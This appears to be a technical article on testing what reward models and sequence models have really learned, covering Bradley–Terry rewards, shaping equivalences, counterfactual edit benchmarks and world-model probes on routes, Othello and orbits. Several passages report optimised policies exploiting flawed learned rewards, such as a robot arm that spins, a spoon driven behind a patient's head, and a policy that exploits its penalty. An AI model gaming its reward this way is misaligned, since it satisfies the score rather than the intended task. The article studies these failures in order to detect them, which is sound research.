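Random codes can score well above zero on MCC because it uses the best match from many candidates. With n examples, the correlation between a random code and a factor has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the largest of m such correlations is roughly √(2 ln m / n). For 4,096 codes and 400 examples, that is about 0.20. Joshi and colleagues report that pure noise scored 0.83 in a simulation with half as many codes as examples. The formula gives at most 0.61 at that ratio, so it is a poor guide for small samples. It is safer to follow their advice and score random codes directly, with the same numbers of codes, factors and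 examples as in the real test.

### What to report

A report of results should contain:

- the number of pairs, and the accuracy on original and edited cases separately
- pair consistency next to the independence baseline, with the error correlation, for label-changing and label-preserving pairs separately
- results for each kind of edit and each group, on identical templates where the benchmark has them
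- the effect of benign edits that change a similar amount of text, the paired test, and the number of tests run
- the blind baseline for exactly the cases that count towards the score
- for recovered factors, the equivalence class that the claim allows, the metric that matches it, and the score of random codes
- confidence intervals that treat repeated answers about the same text or clip as related

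## Application to reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers use it to train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Robots can learn the same way, with a series of movements in place of the answer. The rule that chooses the words or movements is called a policy, and optimising a policy means training it to score higher.

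People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, so the training data usually consist of comparisons. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The difference between the two rewards is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

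A held-out test counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. A high count does not show what the model rewards, because many different reward functions would rank the test pairs the same way. The test also covers only the answers someone collected, while a policy optimised against the reward model produces whatever answers that model scores highest.

### Rewards that comparisons and demonstrations cannot separate

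*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions cannot be distinguished even with unlimited data. It treats a data source as a function f of the true reward, and the intended use as another function g. The data are sufficient for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). This applies the opening section's definition of identification to rewards.

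One of the main equivalences is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount γ, which is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from a depot through a gate to a customer, with γ = 0.9. Reward A is 10 for the delivery and 0 for every other move. Let Φ be 10 at the gate and 0 elsewhere.

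| Move | Reward A | Amount added | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to gate | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Gate to customer | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Waiting at the gate | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Gate back to depot | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Reward B gives 9 for reaching the gate and nothing for the delivery, yet a direct trip is worth 9 under both rewards (0 + 0.9 × 10 under A, 9 + 0.9 × 0 under B). A robot that stops at the gate forever gets 0 under A. Under B it gets 9 and then loses 1 at every later step, and those discounted losses add up to 9, so its total is also 0. Along any trip, each Φ term cancels against the next, so only the value of Φ at the starting point remains. Comparisons of complete trips from the depot therefore cannot distinguish A from B.

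Demonstrations cannot separate them either, if the demonstrator chooses better actions more often in the way standard methods assume. Demonstrations from someone who always acts optimally narrow the possibilities even less, because they show which action is best but not by how much.

Comparing parts of trips separates the two rewards. Under A, driving to the gate is worth no more than waiting at the depot, while under B it is worth 9 more. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparing all possible fragments, including those of different lengths, determines the reward for every possible move. This result depends on labellers making errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because the error rate then shows how much two fragments differ in reward. If labellers never erred, their choices would show only the order of the fragments, and doubling all the rewards would leave those choices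 unchanged.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Rewards A and B rank all policies in the same order, so a developer who wants the best policy for this depot can use either. The same holds for most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues examined, if the policy will run in the environment that supplied the data.

A reward model that ranks every pair of outcomes correctly can still lead a policy to the wrong choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 under one reward and 10, 1 and 0 under another. The ranking is the same, but a policy may have to choose between getting the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the middle outcome is the better choice under the first reward, while the gamble is better under the second.

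The ambiguity can also matter when the environment changes. Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to lead to a dry road or a wet one. One reward gives 10 for dry and 0 for wet, the other does the reverse, and both average 5, so demonstrations look the same under either. In a place where the road is dry 90% of the time, the averages are 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change in the new environment, a reward learned from such demonstrations can give that action any average value. Comparisons that show which road the robot ended up on would distinguish these two rewards.

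Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to a language model's reward leaves all comparisons between answers to the same prompt unchanged. If every answer to one prompt scores 5 points higher, the best answer to that prompt is still the best. But a developer who discards all answers below a fixed score, whatever the prompt, would be relying on the absolute level of the scores, which the comparisons do not determine.

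### Fifty pairs to settle a constant

Adding the same constant to the reward for every step can change which policy is best. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and gains 50 when it arrives, which ends the trip. If a learned reward is 2 points too high at every step, the van gains a point per move and may earn more by driving in circles than by arriving.

Comparisons can reveal the constant only if the two segments in a pair receive it a different number of times. If both segments last three moves, the constant adds 6 to each total and the margin stays the same. If one van arrives after two moves and then earns nothing more, the constant adds 4 to its total and 6 to the other's. The margin changes by 2, so the comparison carries information about the constant.

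In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with three sets of nearly 500 human comparisons each. They had generated the segments from random moves, and the rewards learned from two of the sets often produced poor driving. They then added 50 pairs to each set in which one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. Near-optimal driving became more common for all three sets, no matter how many of the comparisons they used.

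The labels for the added pairs came from the true reward instead of people, so some of the gain could be due to cleaner data. But the same 50 pairs made little difference to a second learning method that does not have the problem with constants, which suggests that the kind of pair mattered.

The second method assumes that people judge a segment by how far it departs from the best possible driving, not by its total reward. Without instructions to do either, people chose the segment with the higher total 53.7% of the time and the one with the better decisions 68.8% of the time. Training people to use totals raised the first figure to 75.5%. Better pairs help identify the reward only if the learning method also assumes roughly the right model of how people choose.

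### Accurate reward models that led to bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues showed that a reward model's held-out accuracy can reveal little about a policy optimised against it. For each of three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, they generated 52,326 comparisons from that reward and trained a small neural network on them as the reward model. They then optimised one policy against the learned reward and another against the true reward. The last two columns of the table below show the learned reward's scores for both policies.

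| Task | Test accuracy | Success of policy from learned reward | Success of policy from true reward | Learned score, first policy | Learned score, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The learned reward scored the worse policy higher in every task, so poor optimisation cannot explain the poor results. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The learned reward rose as the spoon moved from front to back, instead of depending on its distance from the mouth, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the mouth. The two rules agree until the spoon passes the mouth, which it did in few training examples.

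In the reaching task, the learned reward had picked up a slight correlation between speed and success, and the arm trained to maximise it folded up and spun. Removing inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the policy and slightly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. The training data therefore contained some evidence against the shortcut, and the model had learned a worse rule than the data supported.

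In experiments with errors in the preference labels, Tien and colleagues found that reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data that scored 98.5%.

A reward model may also need more information than the policy does. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's position from both the reward model and the policy in a feeding task, the policy succeeded only 4.0% of the time, because the reward model gave a high reward for bringing an empty spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, also without seeing the food.

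These results come from small networks on simulated tasks, so they provide little evidence about how often a large language-model reward would fail in the same way. They do show that a reward model can be highly accurate and still produce an almost useless policy.

### Combinations the data never contained

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse preference data as a causal experiment, in which the prompt and its two answers are the treatment and the person's choice is the outcome. The recorded choices can then predict how people would choose between other answers if three conditions hold:

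- The recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those answers (consistency).
- Nothing unmeasured affects both which texts a person sees and how that person chooses (unconfoundedness).
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing (positivity).

The last condition is impossible to meet for whole texts, but a weaker one is enough if a few features, such as truthfulness and length, determine the reward. The weaker condition is that every combination of these features can appear.

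Strong correlation between features lowers accuracy even when the training data includes every combination of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a reward as ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. UltraFeedback, the real dataset they drew on, has a correlation of 0.63. A model trained with a correlation of 0.6 scored 67.8% on new cases with the same correlation and 59.7% on cases where the correlation was negative, a gap of about 8 points. Correlation in the training data accounts for only about 3 of those points, because the negative cases are harder anyway. A model trained with no correlation scored 69.3% on new uncorrelated cases and 64.5% on the negative ones, a gap of about 5 points.

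Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a two-part dataset from Anthropic. One part contains requests for help, with labels for the more helpful answer, and the other contains prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with labels for the more harmless one. The kind of prompt reveals the labeller's objective. A rule that ignores the stated objective and picks the more helpful answer to a request and the more harmless answer to a provocation fits these data as well as a rule that follows the objective.

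An earlier study had added artificial labels for the missing combinations of prompt and objective, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could train on different mixtures and test on all four combinations. They compared three reward model designs, each given the objective as an input. When prompt and objective always matched in training, as in the original dataset, all three designs did well on matching test cases and scored just below 55% on mismatched ones. Guessing would give 50%, but the better baseline here is a model that follows the prompt and ignores the objective. Its score would be the share of pairs on which the two objectives agree.

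Every design improved as the training data included more inconsistent cases. The best design learns a summary of the text and is trained with a penalty if the objective can be predicted from that summary. It reduced reliance on the kind of prompt when the data contained some exceptions, but it could not make up for having none. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend assigning prompts to labellers at random, instead of having people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

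### Editing the preferred answer

A builder can look for a shortcut in a finished reward model by changing an answer's surface and comparing the margins. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this during training, but the same measurements work as a test. They remove headings, bullet points, filler or overconfident phrases from the preferred answer and leave the rejected answer alone. The quantities are

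m = r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)

m′ = r(x, edited preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)

change = |m − m′|

and the preference flips if m′ is below zero.

In an invented example, a preferred answer with headings and bold type scores 2.4 and a plain rejected answer scores 1.6, so m = 0.8. Removing the formatting lowers the preferred answer's score to 1.3, so m′ = −0.3, a change of 1.1, and the preference flips. Deleting a repeated summary from the original answer instead lowers its score only to 2.3, so m′ = 0.7, a change of 0.1, and the preference stays the same. In this pair, the reward model depends on the formatting and hardly at all on the repetition.

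The definition needs two adjustments. It counts a flip whenever m′ is negative, even if the model already preferred the wrong answer, so a test should count only pairs where m was positive. The change also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the change without altering any preference, so comparing two reward models requires dividing each model's change by the typical size of its margins.

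The edits come from fixed rules, which avoids the invalid edits that language models often write. An edited answer must share at least 55% of its tokens (words and word fragments) with the original, or 85% in mathematics and 75% in code, where it must also keep every number. An edit that deletes an important warning could still pass these checks, so the benchmark's builder would have to read a sample of the edits. People may reasonably prefer a well-formatted answer, so the builder would also have to decide whether formatting should count. The benchmark would also need benign edits of similar size as a control.

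During training, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of pairs with large changes or flips, to as little as a tenth. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 this way and compared them on three public benchmarks with models given ordinary Bradley–Terry training. "Hard" is the part of RM-Bench where surface features are the least reliable guide. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | RewardBench | RewardBench2 |
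|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary | 91.3 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 90.3 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The gain is largest on the hard cases, as expected if the method reduces reliance on surface features. But random scores would get 50% of these pairs right, so the smaller model improved from below chance to chance level.

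A pair's sensitivity also depended on the model's state when it was measured. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, and kept the weights fixed, the smaller model scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, lower than with ordinary training. A list of "shortcut-prone" pairs compiled with one reward model may therefore be of little use for testing another.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a paired test that adds a feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. This is more demanding than editing the better answer alone. Suppose the better answer's real advantage adds 0.5 to its reward, the feature adds 0.8, and at first only the better answer has the feature. The margin is 1.3. Removing the feature from the better answer reduces the margin to 0.5, so the reward model still prefers that answer. Adding the feature to the worse answer as well brings the margin to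 −0.3, and the model now prefers the worse answer. The first edit alone would show a large change in margin, but not that the feature can outweigh quality. The comparison is fair only if the better answer remains better after both edits.

### Letting the reward model guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to find its failures, without a list of suspected features. A language model trained to give preferred answers writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, the method picks one of the most likely next tokens that lowers the reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, the method uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward.

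A new answer counts as a failure if it is good but scores below the rejected answer in the original pair, or if it is bad but scores above the preferred answer. The search found failures among good answers more effectively than random changes or prompts that named specific attributes to vary. For bad answers, those simpler methods also worked.

Pathmanathan and Huang then generated such cases for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, added the failures to the training data with corrected labels, and retrained the model. To test the new model, they had another language model pad the test answers and capitalise, repeat or misspell harmful words in them. On average, these changes reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than the original's.

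Whether a generated answer is labelled correctly depends on the writer having stayed good or bad throughout. Two other language models checked whether the answers belonged to their intended class, but no humans labelled the generated answers used for retraining. Steering towards low rewards also tends to select answers that really are worse, for the same reason that a model's apparent failures include a high share of mislabelled questions. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human preferences on the generated cases, which would reduce the risk of wrong labels.

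### From test scores to optimised behaviour

Optimising a policy is a search for answers that a single reward model scores highly. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores one answer in a thousand above all the rest. A random test of 512 answers has only a 40% chance of including one of them, and they would barely affect accuracy. But a developer who generates 1,000 answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose one of them 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). A test can therefore predict behaviour after optimisation only if it covers the kinds of answer that the optimisation will find.

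Some evidence suggests that closing a known gap improves behaviour. The 50 added pairs led to better driving, and removing misleading inputs led to better reaching. Pathmanathan and Huang optimised language models against their retrained reward model by three common methods and report that the usefulness, readability and diversity of the answers did not decline. This suggests that retraining the reward model did no harm, but it does not show that the answers improved.

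Tien and colleagues, however, found that higher accuracy sometimes came with a worse policy. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made performance even worse in their experiment, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Liu and colleagues did not optimise a policy, so the gains in their table show only better ranking of existing answers. A good score on counterfactual pairs is a reason to expect fewer failures of the kinds the pairs cover, but it does not replace optimising a policy and judging the results independently of the reward model. A useful way to do this is to follow Tien and colleagues in comparing the optimised policy with one that people judge to be better. If the reward model scores its own optimised policy higher, pairs of outputs from the two policies can serve as new test cases.

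Training a reward model on the same kinds of edit that a test uses also makes the test less informative. If developers teach a reward model to ignore headings and bullet points, it will pass a test that removes them, whether it has learned to judge content or now rewards a confident tone instead. Liu and colleagues report that DynaCF reduced changes and flips under their edits, but the method used the same kinds of edit to set its training weights, so the public benchmarks are better evidence. However, one of those benchmarks, RM-Bench, was designed to test sensitivity to style, which DynaCF targets directly.

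When Liu and colleagues added the edited answers as extra training examples, the smaller model's RM-Bench score fell from 73.1% to 72.6% with a small weight on these examples and to 71.8% with a larger one. Both scores were still above the 69.0% from ordinary training.

Builders can keep the test informative by reserving whole kinds of edit for it, not just new examples of the edits used in training. If training removes formatting and filler, the test might change tone or add false citations. Pathmanathan and Huang's misspellings and capital letters are closer to this design, because they did not come from the search that produced the training cases. Builders should also rerun the search on the retrained model.

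## Application to sequence models and the process behind their data

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series, such as the next word in a sentence, move in a game or position of a planet. A model that predicts well may have recovered the process that produces the series, or it may have learned other patterns that also give the right next item. The difference matters when someone uses the model for a new purpose, such as finding a way around a closed street.

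For these tests, a world model is a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of four rooms, starting in room 1. Each step is L (left) or R (right), and the robot can't go left from room 1 or right from room 4. The states are the rooms, and the rule assigns each series of steps to the room where it ends. R and RRL both end in room 2, so exactly the same steps can follow either.

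### Why nearly perfect prediction is not enough

The corridor is a deterministic finite automaton, with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for how each symbol changes the state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) count an automaton as recovered if the model can generate every legal sequence and no illegal one. They prove that this happens exactly when the model allows the right set of next symbols after every legal sequence, so exact next-symbol prediction would be enough to show recovery.

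A model can predict almost perfectly without having identified the process behind its data. If a robot moves left (L) or right (R) along a corridor of 1,000 rooms, a model that always allows both moves is right in every room except the two at the ends, even though it doesn't track the robot's position. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random makes only legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

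Two states can allow the same next symbols but differ in the longer sequences they allow. In the four-room corridor, the robot can go either way from rooms 2 and 3, but it can take two steps right (RR) from room 2 and not from room 3. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is accepted from one and not the other. That continuation may be long, so a test has to cover more than the next symbol.

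Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this result. The same-state test takes two sequences that end in the same state, such as R and RRL, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The different-state test takes two sequences that end in different states, such as R and RR, and checks whether the model correctly identifies which continuations are allowed after one but not the other.

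The model that always allows both steps passes the same-state test and fails the different-state test. Another faulty model might count only the R steps. It would correctly distinguish R from RR, but it would fail the same-state test because it would place the robot in room 2 after R and in room 3 after RRL. A benchmark needs both tests for the same reason that it needs both label-preserving and label-changing edits.

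### A street map that the directions did not reveal

Vafa and colleagues built a realistic case by turning taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of compass directions, each starting with the ride's origin and destination. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

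Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The table's third column shows how often a simple classifier could read the current intersection from the model's activations. The same-state score is the share of pairs for which 30 sampled continuations revealed no difference. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that really separate the two states, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model finds.

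| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Intersection readable from activations | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Scores depended heavily on the length of the continuations. When Vafa and colleagues compared only single next turns, the model trained on random walks scored 100% on the same-state test.

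They also reconstructed a map from this model's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the model's map.

One experiment tested whether the models could still produce valid routes after random legal turns replaced some of their own. The model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time with no turns replaced, 69% with 1% replaced, and 8% with 10% replaced. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced.

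Some of the low scores have less worrying explanations. A perfect route-finder should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would miss many continuations that separate two states and get a low recall even with a perfect map. Detours also take a model trained on shortest paths onto routes unlike its training data. Neither explanation applies to the model trained on random walks, which still failed the same-state test half the time. But that test is strict. It counts a continuation as allowed if each turn has a probability above 1%, so a pair fails if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. The detour results suggest that this model's inconsistencies rarely affect its route-finding.

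The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, both of which nearly always predicted legal moves. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on the same-state test, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When 10% of moves were replaced, the synthetic-game model still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship-game model. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so their games contain less evidence about the rules.

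Eight language models, all now old, were also evaluated on a version of the tests based on clues about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But its same-state score was only 0.21, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

### The inductive bias probe

These tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a model generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same examples. If a model has learned a game's board positions, it should find it natural to treat two move lists alike when they lead to the same board. The probe works as follows:

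1. Choose the world model to test for.
2. Make a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state. For a game, give each board a random label of 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences of moves accordingly.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on this dataset, and record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 datasets, starting from the original pretrained model each time.
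5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Let m_D(x) be the prediction for sequence x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and let φ(x) be the state of x. The two scores, averaged over datasets and pairs, are

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. In an invented example from the corridor, R and RRL end in room 2, while RR and RRRL end in room 3. After fine-tuning on four datasets, a model makes these predictions:

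| Dataset | R (room 2) | RRL (room 2) | RR (room 3) | RRRL (room 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each dataset has two same-room pairs, and the predictions agree in 6 of the 8 comparisons, so R-IB is 0.75. Each dataset also has four different-room pairs, and the predictions agree in 8 of the 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 0.5. A perfect learner would also average 0.5 on D-IB, because two rooms with random labels have the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

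For continuous outputs, the test instead measures the distance between the model's predictions for two inputs. It compares this with the distance between the predictions of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state, for the same inputs.

### Accurate orbits and a wrong force law

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

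In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model did badly on the probe for this state. After fine-tuning, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

A more direct test used the force itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. On five samples of predictions, the search returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),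 which doesn't even include the distance. An oracle that looked up the two nearest known states gave predictions from which the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because all the samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set. A single complicated function could yield all five formulas if no short formula fitted it well. The model's predictions were wrong in either case.

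Part of the task was also unidentifiable from the original trajectories. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so it can't be inferred from the path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by rescaling the forces in our own solar system so that the planet's mass dropped out, and by supplying two true values for each test system in the larger experiment. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths. This model did no better on the probe, and its predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

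### Legal moves in place of positions

The other two tests used Othello and a corridor like the one above, with an extra symbol for staying put. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on each. In a corridor of five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. The best network, an LSTM (an older recurrent design), scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher in shorter corridors.

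In Othello, the trained networks scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on R-IB and between 0.61 and 0.80 on D-IB. The sequences for this test were all different orderings of the same moves, so a network could not appear to recognise boards just by checking which moves two sequences had in common.

The networks seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs with the same ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. This error is to be expected, because next-move training does little to reward distinguishing such boards.

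They also fine-tuned each network on new questions about the board, such as which player has more pieces. The table shows three of the five kinds of network, each with and without earlier training on Othello games.

| Network | Trained on games first | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on "who has more pieces?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (a simple recurrent network) | no | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| RNN | yes | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
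| Transformer | no | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2 (a newer sequence design) | no | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores learned such questions better. They combine the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which is higher for better scores, and give its correlation with accuracy on three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new questions. For example, training the transformer on games raised its accuracy by 20 points, while its R-IB stayed the same and its D-IB fell. The probe may still detect whether a network generalises by board position, but these results don't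 support using it to predict which network will be most useful for a new task.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

A low probe score is evidence only against the world model that the researcher chose to test. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this, and their comparison with legal moves is one way to test an alternative. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found another alternative for the planets. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. A model could predict positions by fitting an ellipse to the path so far and continuing the curve, without computing any force.

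Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simulated orbits and tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from the activations. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect recovery. The results depended on how many past positions the model could use.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

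The Keplerian model, which had the longer history, also predicted positions more accurately, so choosing models by held-out error would favour it. Newton's law and a fitted ellipse give the same positions on undisturbed orbits, so a suitable adversarial case would be a planet that receives a sudden push. Positions from before the push would mislead someone fitting an ellipse to the whole path, but someone using Newton's law would need only positions from after it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

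They also trace part of the original failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the published model, a linear formula recovered the bins' positions with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. Such an imprecise map would make it difficult to compute a force that depends on distance.

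Liu and colleagues' remedy may not transfer directly, however. Every star in their simulations has the same mass, so two positions are enough to predict the third. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied tenfold, and a model would need a longer history to infer it.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

The probe changes the model's weights before measuring anything. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this can destroy the knowledge the probe is meant to measure. They instead leave the model unchanged, train a linear formula to predict physical quantities from its activations, and test the formula on systems outside the training range. In their experiments, these predictions had correlations above 0.90 with the true quantities, while methods that adapted the model could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

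Internò and colleagues also repeated the orbital experiment. During fine-tuning, the model's deeper layers changed sharply and switched from relying on quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, to relying on constants such as mass. They conclude that the original model contained the physics and that the measurement corrupted it.

Full fine-tuning did little damage for a simulated turbulent gas, where the correlation was 0.83 with the model unchanged and 0.81 afterward. Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, it produced accurate energy readings from a model that had failed to learn the dynamics. In the Othello experiments, the transformer's probe scores hardly changed between 50 and 500 fine-tuning steps (R-IB stayed at 0.71, and D-IB went from 0.62 to 0.63), which is evidence against steadily growing damage there.

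Vafa and colleagues had given a reason in advance for not relying on readings from activations. Several different descriptions of the state may be readable, and the reading doesn't show which one the model uses. The planets provide a good example. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

which is a linear formula. If a model's activations contain these three positions accurately enough, anyone can read the acceleration from them, even if the model found the next position by fitting an ellipse. The two methods therefore answer different questions. A reading from the unchanged model shows what information it contains, while the probe shows what it relies on when it learns a new task by fine-tuning. Someone who plans to fine-tune the model needs the second answer, even if fine-tuning is what causes the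 failure.

### Whether the results apply to large language models

Most of these networks were small and trained on a single kind of data. But a large language model's training data includes physics textbooks, so it could use Newton's law without inferring it from orbits. Vafa and colleagues tried a reduced version of the force experiment on three large models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes".

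Anyone who recognised the numbers as gravitational forces could have solved the task from a single example. In one prompt, the star is at the origin, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance is about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the outcome there. Most of the models' predictions were nevertheless poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

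The failure is informative because the law was surely in these models' training data, but recalling a law and recognising where it applies are different skills. The experiment covered only five solar systems and omitted the full probe, which would have required fine-tuning. It is also over a year old, so it is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Asking for the causal model itself

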